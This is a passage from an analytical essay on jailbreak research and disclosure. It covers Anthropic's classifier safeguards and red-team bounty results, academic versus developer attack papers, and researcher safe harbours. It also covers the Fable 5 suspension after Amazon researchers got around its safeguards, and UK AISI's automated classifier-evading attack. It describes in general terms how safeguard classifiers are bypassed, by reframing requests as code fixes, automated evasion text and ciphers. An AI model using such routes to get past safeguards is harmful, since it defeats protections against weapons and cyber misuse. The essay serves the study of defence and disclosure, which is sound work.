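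They also tried to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder someone carrying out a 50-step scientific process. They assumed a 95% chance of success at each step with an unguarded model. For the guarded one, they used the best participant's results: a 60% chance of a detailed answer, which again gives 95% success, and a 40% chance of a partial answer, which gives 50%. The average chance per step is then

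0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Over 50 steps, the attacker's average chance of finishing falls by a factor of (0.95 / 0.77)^50, or about 36,000. Sharma and colleagues report a median reduction of around 100,000. Both figures hold only if the attacker can't recover from a mistake, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could often ask a follow-up question. The calculation shows why partial protection might be worth having, but the size of the effect is close to guesswork.

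### The 2026 version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported weaknesses in the earlier design. The output classifier checked answers without the prompt, so it could miss harmful answers that looked harmless out of context. The researchers replaced it with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and the answer together. This took more compute, so they then looked for ways to avoid using it on every conversation.

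The final design relies on a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it produces large sets of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced the activations. For Google's open Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

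The developers paid outsiders to attack four versions. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
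| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. The first-generation system in this comparison, which was tuned to refuse very little, had done worse than the 2025 prototype. Attackers found four jailbreaks that got it to answer every question, after 27 hours on average.

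The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the gain in security over the first generation is less certain. At the first generation's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. If the discoveries were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The tests also used different Claude models and, for some versions, different questions and payments.

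Cunningham and colleagues say the refusal rate fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from the 2025 chemical-weapons system. Their own first-generation system had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the improvement from that baseline is much smaller. Two of the intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

They measured the 0.05% in December 2025 by running the final version alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version using substantial effort and automated tools. Later in 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that a newer attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

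### Who can inspect, change or reuse the classifiers

A developer controls a safeguard if outsiders need the developer's help to examine, adjust or run it. By that test, Anthropic controls its classifiers but not the idea behind them.

Sharma and colleagues published a full example of a constitution, the instructions they gave the input classifier, their training method and tips for building something similar. They omitted certain details "to preserve system security". They made the classifiers from Claude models, whose weights Anthropic doesn't release, and generated the training data with a helpful-only model that outsiders can't obtain. Outsiders can therefore follow the published method but can't inspect the trained classifiers or repeat the tests on the same system.

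Anthropic has let selected outsiders attack its classifiers, including the bounty participants, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its US counterpart CAISI, the non-profit FAR.AI, and the companies Haize Labs and Gray Swan. These outsiders could test whether the safeguards work, and they found serious problems. They could learn less about what the classifiers block unnecessarily, because that depends on traffic only Anthropic can see.

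Anthropic also decides when to apply its classifiers. Hughes and colleagues could switch off Google's optional safety filter for Gemini, but customers cannot remove a classifier that runs on Anthropic's servers themselves. Only Anthropic can make exceptions, and it already gives approved organisations looser safeguards on its Mythos models. Zhu and colleagues tested five Claude models, three of which had the classifiers (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6).

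Anyone who offers a public service built on an open-weight model could add a similar classifier. They could also add a probe, since they can read the model's activations, which an outside researcher testing Claude can't do. But a classifier only works if someone other than the user runs the model, because a person who downloads the model to misuse it can leave the classifier out.

Other groups have built comparable systems. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a filter that needs little compute to spot dangerous topics and another that needs more to examine what the first one flags. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built and attacked an open-source set of layered safeguards because the security of the developers' own systems was unclear. The team came from FAR.AI and UK AISI, both of which have also tested Anthropic's classifiers. Their decision to build their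 own safeguards suggests that permission to attack a company's system was not enough for the research they wanted to publish.

### Security practice or a convenient choice of problem

Some of the same people worked on the attacks and the defences. Mrinank Sharma and Ethan Perez co-wrote the many-shot, best-of-N, rapid response and bomb-making papers, and both papers on constitutional classifiers. Sharma helped to lead the first classifier paper and wrote most of the second. Nine of the many-shot paper's authors, including its lead author, Cem Anil, also worked on the first classifier paper.

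Publishing an attack with a fix is ordinary in computer security. People who know how an attack works are well placed to stop it, and a researcher who publishes a vulnerability without a fix leaves users exposed. Training a defence on known attacks is also an obvious way to improve it. The rapid response tests included attacks from Microsoft and universities, so Anthropic wasn't only patching weaknesses that its own staff had publicised.

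The dates only partly fit this explanation. Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking before it had a reliable fix, and the first classifier paper came nine months later. The best-of-N team released working code about two months before that paper's classifiers could have become widely known. Neither release fits an aim of never publishing an unfixed vulnerability.

Alternatively, companies may put most of their effort into problems they can solve in their own products. Sharma and colleagues discuss removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model or keeping it out of the training data, either of which could protect a model even after someone downloads it. They rejected the first because it often fails to erase the knowledge, and the second because it is less flexible. They had also tried retraining models on successful attacks, but the training didn't generalize reliably, for example from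 ordinary text to code. These are reasonable technical grounds for choosing classifiers. But Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it also has less to gain than Meta from a fix that still works after a download. We can't tell from the papers alone how much this affected the choice. Records of what Anthropic spent on each approach, and of why it dropped any that were working, would be much better evidence.

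Which subjects a fix covers matters at least as much as who controls it. The classifiers in these tests covered weapons capable of mass casualties, and Sharma and colleagues say that their chemical-weapons version was not trained to catch, for instance, plans for a bank robbery. Most of the many-shot tests had involved other subjects, such as deception and discrimination, so Anthropic's best-tested defence was not designed to stop most of the harmful answers in its own attack paper. Focusing on the worst harms is still sensible, particularly since every classifier blocks some legitimate questions.

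## Did developers take over the role of academic researchers?

Academics kept publishing jailbreaks after developers started doing so, and by 2025 one academic was complaining that most new papers added little. But some academic work now relies heavily on companies, mostly where it needs something only a company has.

The suspicion that developers co-opted academic research combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that developers displaced academics, who now publish fewer attacks than they otherwise would or get less attention for the ones they publish. The second is that academics depend on a company's money, access or staff to do the work. The third is that companies set the agenda, so that academics study the weaknesses a company prefers them to study. The third claim needs separate evidence because a company could influence what researchers study even if they publish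 constantly and take no company money.

### University attacks after April 2024

In April 2024, the month Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking, three researchers at EPFL, a public university in Lausanne, released their own attacks. The later conference version, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2025), reports success rates of 100% against models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and others. The attacks are adaptive, meaning the researchers tailored them to each model, including to the features of its developer's interface.

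The 100% figure comes from a test of only 50 requests, chosen from AdvBench to be distinct from one another. GPT-4 graded the answers, and only its top score counted as a success. The researchers also read the answers and found that GPT-4 had misgraded roughly a fifth of those from one model, Claude 2.1, so the true rate there was lower. On several models the attack could try each request many times, so the result is weak evidence of how often a single try would succeed.

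One of the models was Claude 2.0, on which the many-shot team had reached 31% in its HarmBench test. The two tests used different requests and allowed different numbers of tries, so they don't show which attack is stronger. But three people at a university were able to break Anthropic's model without Anthropic's help, and they released their code and logs, which the many-shot team did not.

Other academics worked on measurement. StrongREJECT, from a Berkeley team, showed in 2024 that many reported jailbreak successes were useless to an attacker, and Wan and colleagues compared the field's automated judges in 2026. *JailMeter* (2026), another method for evaluating jailbreaks, acknowledges support from the National Natural Science Foundation of China. This shows that a team can work on jailbreaks with public money, though one funding statement is weak evidence about a whole field.

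### What the publication counts show

Nobody appears to have counted jailbreak papers by where their authors work, so there is no direct measure of whether developers have displaced academic researchers. The closest counts cover wider fields. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviews public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) gives a base rate for natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language.

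| | Academic or non-profit authors only | Mixed | Company authors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 safety datasets | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| 58,687 NLP papers | 72% | 25% | 3% |

Companies took part in about half of the safety datasets but just over a quarter of the NLP papers. Part of the difference arises because the NLP papers go back to 2000, and companies had a smaller share for most of that time. The safety figure also covers datasets rather than attacks. Still, companies seem unusually active in safety research, though teams with no company authors produced more datasets than any other group.

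Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025. They found 795 from six American universities and 383 from five companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sample understates academic output because it leaves out all other universities, including EPFL.

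*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) ranks institutions by how many papers on language models they published each year from 2019 to 2024. Companies dominated the early years. By 2024 the leaders included Tsinghua and Zhejiang universities in China, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. If companies were pushing academics out of research on language models, the ranking should have moved the other way. Jailbreak research could be an exception, but there is no obvious reason for it to be, since an attack usually costs far less than training a model.

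Company papers do get cited more. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a company with two of the four authors got half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI with 119,845 citations, and the universities published 3,578 with 78,858. Company papers therefore averaged about 78 citations each, and university papers about 22. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

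Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar gap by looking instead at the funding statements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry's share of all the papers rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. The data end in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they describe the field that jailbreak research grew out of and contain almost nothing about jailbreaks.

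These gaps don't show that academics lost readers. Company papers often describe systems that many other researchers use, a few famous papers can raise an average a lot, and a company can leave its weaker work unpublished. If developers had displaced academics, citations to academic jailbreak papers should have fallen after April 2024 relative to citations to academic papers on a similar problem that developers had not worked on. Comparing yearly citations to the EPFL paper and *Many-shot Jailbreaking* would be an easy first step, although two papers are too few to answer the question.

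### Would fewer routine attack papers be a loss?

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Rando, a former doctoral student at ETH Zurich, argues that academics write too many papers of this kind. His post appeared in ICLR Blogposts, a series attached to the machine-learning conference where the EPFL team presented its paper. He compares the field to the contest around ImageNet, in which research teams competed for small gains in accuracy on a collection of labelled photographs.

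Rando asks researchers to decide whether they have found a new vulnerability or only a better way to exploit a known one. By his standards, a good paper breaks a model or defence that its makers claim is robust, or examines a new type of product or input. Everybody knows that fictional scenarios can fool a model, so he thinks researchers learn nothing from another one, or from a small change that gets an old attack past a patch. As evidence that incremental improvements don't matter much, he points out that researchers still test robustness with the 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues and ignore its slightly stronger successors.

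The attack came from a mostly academic and non-profit team, and researchers were still using it as a standard test after the developers' best-known papers had appeared. This is also evidence that developers did not take over the role of academic researchers.

If Rando is right, science would lose little by leaving the routine search for attacks to companies. They have to do it anyway, and they can do it before releasing a model, when a fix protects the most people. Academics would have more time for harder questions.

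The developers' best-known papers, however, were not routine by Rando's standards. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" extended a known trick, but applied it to a new product feature and measured how its strength grew. "Best-of-N Jailbreaking" broke a defence designed to withstand jailbreaks and tested models that accept speech. Companies presumably do most of their routine attack-finding in private. So far, they have competed with academics for the interesting papers as well as doing the routine work.

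Rando includes replies from colleagues, some of whom told him that incremental projects bring people into the field and build knowledge that may later lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees but would rather those people learned on more promising problems. Others said that researchers are bad at judging the importance of their own work, so reviewers should share the responsibility, which he also accepts.

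Another reply was that models have become harder to break. Rando agrees that they have in practice, but he credits most of the progress to closed products with many components. He warns that because these products are closed, it is harder to evaluate them and to tell whether anyone understands the underlying problem better.

His argument is about what a paper adds to scientific knowledge, and it is weaker for independent checks. Suppose a company announces that its new model resists all known jailbreaks, and a student reruns the old ones and finds that several still work. The student has discovered no new vulnerability and would have trouble publishing at a leading conference, but has shown the public that the company's claim is false. The company could run the same test but would have less reason to publish the result.

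### What outsiders cannot do alone

In 2023 Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in the journal *Science* that industry was taking the lead in basic AI research. Thompson told the news site of the MIT Sloan business school that the data showed academics were getting "priced out". The reason is the cost of the computing and data that large models need.

Developers have taken over little of the research on attacks. The EPFL team attacked open-weight models, and reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through interfaces that those companies sell to any customer. The best-of-N team also worked mainly through such interfaces. Developers have taken over much more of the research on defences. Anthropic's first classifier paper relied on an unreleased model to write the training data and on bounty participants who spent thousands of hours attacking the resulting system. Few university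 groups could pay for that.

How much outsiders depend on a company therefore varies with what they want to find out:

| Task | Company staff | Outsiders with a paid account | Outsiders with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and measure an attack | Yes | Yes, unless the company closes the account | Yes |
| Compare stages of the model's training | Yes | No | Only if the developer released them |
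| Retrain the model to test a fix | Yes | Only with the fine-tuning the company sells | Yes, if they can afford the computing |
| Tell which safeguard blocked a request | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Measure false refusals on a company's real traffic | Yes | No | No |

Open-weight models give outside researchers much of the access that a developer's own staff have. Ackerman and Panickssery, for example, could try their own version of Anthropic's retraining experiment on a small Llama model, but not on Claude.

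Closed products are also harder to diagnose. Longpre and colleagues note that when one refuses a request, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a filter caught the prompt, the model itself declined, or the interface cut the answer short. The problem has probably grown since 2024 because Anthropic has added separate classifiers to some of its models. A researcher who sees only a refusal can't easily tell whether it came from better safety training or from the classifier alone.

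Strauss and colleagues list other information that only companies hold, such as conversation records, safety incident reports and internal test results. They argue that outsiders can hardly verify companies' safety claims without it. This overstates the difficulty of checking whether a model resists a given attack, because outsiders can try the attack. The argument is fair for claims about how often people actually misuse a model or how many legitimate users a safeguard blocks.

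Outsiders with an account also need the interface to stay the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models stopped working after one interface feature began to behave differently. Their own attacks on OpenAI's models used information about the model's probabilities, which OpenAI's interface provided and Claude's did not. A company has an obvious security reason to withdraw a feature that helps attackers, but researchers then lose a way to measure how close a model is to failing.

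Companies can offer more access to people they choose. OpenAI has given safety researchers early access to some of its services, on terms that let it review their prompts and end their access without notice. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers had the strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI improved their chances of getting into its access programmes. This came from informal conversations, so it shows only what researchers believed, and some applications may have gone unanswered because the team was overworked. Anthropic similarly chose which academics to tell about many-shot jailbreaking before publication.

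### Company supervisors and joint papers

Researchers in fellowships such as MATS depend more closely on a frontier developer when their mentors work for one. This was the case in the best-of-N project, which Anthropic also helped to fund.

Academics and company staff also write papers together. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) has 14 authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Sander Schulhoff, a MATS fellow, are also authors.

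Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. People who create such defences usually test them against a fixed list of attacks, or against automated attacks that are weak or not designed with the defence in mind. Nasr and colleagues designed their attacks around each defence and put considerable resources into improving them, using both automated methods and people. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 were close to zero.

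Academics seem to have worked with companies on this idea rather than lost it to them. The EPFL team had argued for adaptive attacks on language models a year and a half earlier, and had taken its definition of the term from a 2020 paper led by Tramèr. Tramèr then helped apply the idea on a larger scale with people from three competing companies.

The paper may still make academics more dependent. If a defence is only convincing after a well-resourced team has tried hard to break it, a university group proposing one needs a large budget or a partner that has one. The higher standard is good for science, because the old tests gave badly misleading results, but it is also a more plausible way for companies to price academics out of jailbreak research than anything in the many-shot or best-of-N papers.

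Ties to industry are common throughout AI, so finding them in jailbreak research is weak evidence that developers had a special plan for it. Gnewuch and Ruas cite a finding that 59% of papers on ethical and social questions in leading AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. They also cite an estimate that a quarter of the AI researchers at five top institutions move to industry.

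The ties matter more if they change what researchers report, and there is little sign of that in the best-known case. Anthropic funded the best-of-N team, which reported a 78% success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an unflattering result for the company. The EPFL team, which had no company co-authors, reported 100% on the same model, but it used a different attack and different requests, so the gap is not evidence that Anthropic's funding softened the best-of-N result. This comparison covers only published papers, so it leaves out any project that a supervisor talked a fellow out of, or that a fellow never proposed because it might offend a future employer.

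People with industry ties do criticise companies in public. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) accuse developers of silencing researchers and say that developers have incentives to play down the researchers' findings. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. But both hold established positions, so their willingness to speak out is weaker evidence that a fellow who hopes to be hired by one of these companies would do the same.

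### Permission to test and to publish

Even researchers who don't need money or special models still need permission, because they can lose their accounts or be sued for breaking a company's terms of service. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments.

Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. Researchers have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company can't be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, a power that Anthropic and Meta reserved for themselves at the time. The promise covers only civil claims, so a researcher who generates illegal material could still face prosecution. Researchers had reason to fear lawsuits, because companies had already used American computer-misuse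 law against security researchers.

A technical safe harbour protects the researcher's account, but it is harder to arrange because a researcher who tests jailbreaks sends much the same prompts as a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a university or another trusted organisation could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan has already acted as a similar intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Without such an intermediary, Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies could run a transparent appeals process for suspended accounts.

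Social media was also the main cautionary example for Longpre and colleagues, who feared that AI companies would copy the platforms, which had restricted researchers' access and threatened some of them with legal action. The comparison fits research on actual misuse better than research on new attacks. Someone who studies a social network needs the platform's records, while someone who studies jailbreaks can produce the evidence by sending prompts and can switch to another model after a ban. In other respects AI researchers are worse off, as Longpre and colleagues point out, because they usually need an account and can't see what a model tells other users.

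The proposal had one quick success when OpenAI, after seeing an early draft, extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though what that covered remained somewhat unclear. Progress then slowed, and in February 2025 *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

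That spring Longpre and a larger group published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), it made three recommendations: a standard form for reporting flaws, legal and technical safe harbours, and a central body to coordinate disclosure. Because a flaw in one model often exists in others, the central body would send each report to every affected company. It would also keep a public record of what developers did about each flaw.

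Part of this now exists as FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one submission into a report for all the organisations concerned. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They built it with 49 experts from 32 organisations and consulted Anthropic and Google. When it launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly.

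In January HackerOne (2026), which had run Anthropic's 2025 bounty, announced a shared standard called the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. Companies that adopt it promise to exempt good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and not to take legal action against it. The statement protects researchers only if the company that owns the model has adopted it. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that don't count as ordinary security vulnerabilities.

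By August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, where they had one. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted selected researchers who signed a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred them from disclosing even weaknesses it had already fixed, unless it consented. For cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, however, Anthropic let anyone report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, although the programme paid nothing.

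These conditions matter more to academics than to most bounty hunters, because academics need publications to get jobs and grants. For weapons-related jailbreaks, the companies' programmes authorised testing only by people who gave up control over publication. Independent checks would be especially valuable in this area, but secrecy is valuable too, because a published jailbreak could help someone build a weapon before the company fixes the flaw.

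Barton-Cooper and Gleave want narrower agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. Most academics could probably accept those terms. Wei and colleagues withheld the exact prompts for their strongest attacks in 2023, and their paper still became one of the field's main explanations of why jailbreaks work.

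## What happens when an outsider finds the weakness?

A developer that publishes an attack on its own model chooses the date, the amount of detail and which model to cover. When an outsider finds the weakness, the developer has to share those choices or loses them. In June 2026 Anthropic lost nearly all of them, and withdrew its two newest models for more than two weeks over a jailbreak it considered minor. Other outside discoveries that year caused far less disruption, and some of the people who made them had trouble getting a reply.

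All of these outsiders reported what they found. According to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), others keep a new jailbreak secret so that they can use it before AI companies fix the weakness. The public cases therefore can't show how outsiders usually behave.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for general use, so its safeguards had to stop the public from using the model's hacking abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on this problem in the month before launch.

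Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on both models on 12 June, three days after the launch. Export controls are legal limits on supplying a technology to foreigners. These covered all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody.

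Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 less than five hours after receiving the US government's order. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to the company statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, and his access ended at 9:59 p.m.

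Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and is a partner in Project Glasswing, so it could easily have warned Anthropic first and given it time to respond. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether Amazon did so, or how the report reached the government. If Amazon did warn Anthropic, the government intervened in a disclosure that was already under way. Otherwise, Anthropic had no chance to fix the problem before it had to withdraw the product.

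### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

The government cited its national security powers, but Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details. Anthropic had to work out the reason from what officials told it, so the public knows the government's case mainly through Anthropic, which rejected it.

By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, so only its safeguards keep the public from using those abilities. An official who heard that somebody had got past them within three days had good reason to worry about what else might get through. This reasoning is an inference, and officials may have had other reasons for concern.

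Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the capability widely available. On 12 June it wrote that the method was essentially to ask the model to fix the flaws in a particular piece of software, and that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. By 30 June it had tested other models on the same material, and several weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit code.

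The passages Willison quotes from the 12 June statement describe only the search for known flaws, not the exploit code. Anthropic may not have known about the code yet, but its first description made the finding seem less serious than its later one did.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the Amazon demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the method could do. The flaws were already known, so other models may have found them easily, perhaps because their training data included descriptions of them. A better test would be to apply the method to software with flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and check whether Fable 5 finds them too. Anthropic wrote that the method gave access to just one kind of borderline behaviour, but it didn't describe such a test.

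Anthropic also argued that its safeguards had largely worked. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, the Amazon researchers had got into the margin but not beyond it. The tests on other models support this. But Anthropic also decides where the margin ends and harmful requests begin, so it was judging the breach by its own standard.

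Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped establish bug bounties, said that no jailbreak had occurred. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, she was the only outside expert who had read the report behind the ban. Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security problems but had agreed to repair it, and later wrote scripts to test the result. Moussouris considered this standard defensive work. She joined more than a hundred security leaders in signing an open letter that asked the government to reverse the controls. She thought the controls would hurt defenders more than attackers because they didn't cover open-weight or Chinese models.

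Moussouris knows the subject well. From 2013 to 2017 she served in the expert group that renegotiated the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 countries on exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Those negotiations produced exemptions for defensive security research. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. In an interview that Willison (2026) quotes, she said that the company had given her the White House's report for her opinion and wasn't paying her. Her reading may well be correct, but a reviewer the government had also accepted would have been more persuasive.

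Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. The researchers got an answer to a kind of request that Anthropic had set Fable 5's safeguards to block. People who care about whether safeguards hold can reasonably call that a jailbreak, while people who care about whether the answer could do harm can just as reasonably say it was not one.

### The return of Fable 5 and the new filter

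On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Customers had been without Fable 5 for about 18 days, which The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* rounds down to two weeks. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

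Fable 5 came back with a new safeguard classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave no figure for altered versions of the technique. Peng and colleagues had found in their 2024 tests of quickly retrained classifiers that altered versions of an attack got through more often than attacks of the original kind.

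The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. As The Decoder points out, users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive. Moussouris had warned during the ban that making AI worse at finding bugs and checking repairs would be counterproductive.

Anthropic therefore made its product less useful in order to block something it considered harmless. It had taken much longer to fully fix many-shot jailbreaking, which produced answers that its policies plainly forbade. The obvious difference is that in June 2026 it couldn't sell Fable 5 until the government was satisfied. Government testing only indirectly supports Anthropic's view of the risk. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards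 were already that strong, the new classifier may have helped Anthropic reach an agreement more than it improved security.

The episode also led Anthropic to promise to notify the government quickly when it identifies a significant jailbreak, and to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

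### Six weeks' notice from the UK AI Security Institute

Four months earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had dealt with a more serious finding without interrupting their products. In February 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) described an automated attack that finds text which stops safeguard classifiers from flagging harmful requests. The attack worked on Anthropic's classifiers against biological misuse and on OpenAI's equivalent for prompts to GPT-5. All six authors were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two were also at Oxford.

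Until then, successful attacks on these systems had depended on human skill. In Anthropic's public challenge in early 2025, people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version of its classifiers and found one fully universal jailbreak. The institute's attack also produced universal jailbreaks, but a computer did nearly all of the searching after the institute's researchers had spent months developing the method.

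The institute told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publishing it. Both companies then reproduced the attack with the institute and started work on defences, and Anthropic shared some early results with Davies and colleagues. Anthropic also confirmed that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten its classifiers using only what an ordinary customer can see, and that the result would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI confirmed a similar claim about GPT-5. The institute and the companies had therefore agreed on the basic facts before the public heard about the attack, which didn't happen with Fable 5.

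Six weeks is less than half of the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues gave as the usual waiting period. But Davies and colleagues argue that the attack exploits basic properties of classifiers and that developers cannot simply patch it, so a longer wait would not have produced a complete fix. They recommend watching for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each exchange on its own.

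Davies and colleagues also held back the code, significant details of the method and the text that beat the two companies' systems. Authors who withhold details usually have to assume that this will slow attackers down. Here, they tested it by watching experienced research engineers try to rebuild the attack from the public version of the paper, and concluded that doing so would still take substantial further research. This is useful evidence about what competent people can do with the paper, but a well-funded team with more time might do better.

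The institute's reasons for publishing resemble those Anthropic gave for many-shot jailbreaking in 2024. The institute thought that sophisticated attackers were probably exploring similar ideas already, and that developers would defend their systems better if they knew about this kind of attack. Anthropic described many-shot jailbreaking in enough detail for others to try it, but the institute deliberately made its attack hard to repeat. Biological misuse is more dangerous than most of the subjects in Anthropic's tests, which helps to justify the extra caution.

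The attack was less of a practical threat than the results alone suggest. Developing it took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. The queries cost only $330 and $210, but the classifiers flagged a great many of them. The companies did not ban the institute's accounts, but an ordinary customer would probably have lost access long before finishing, as Davies and colleagues acknowledge.

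The exempt accounts also show how closely the institute worked with the companies. Anthropic supplied the questions for the final test on Claude, while the institute wrote its own for GPT-5. As an independent government body, the institute could publish an unflattering result about both companies, but an outsider without exempt accounts could not easily have produced it.

### A university report that brought few replies

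Thomas Rivasseau, who works at McGill University, had no such relationship with the companies. He found that some models would answer harmful requests in coded messages that safeguard classifiers didn't recognise. He contacted Anthropic, OpenAI and Google months before his paper, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, came out in September 2026, and their responses were very different.

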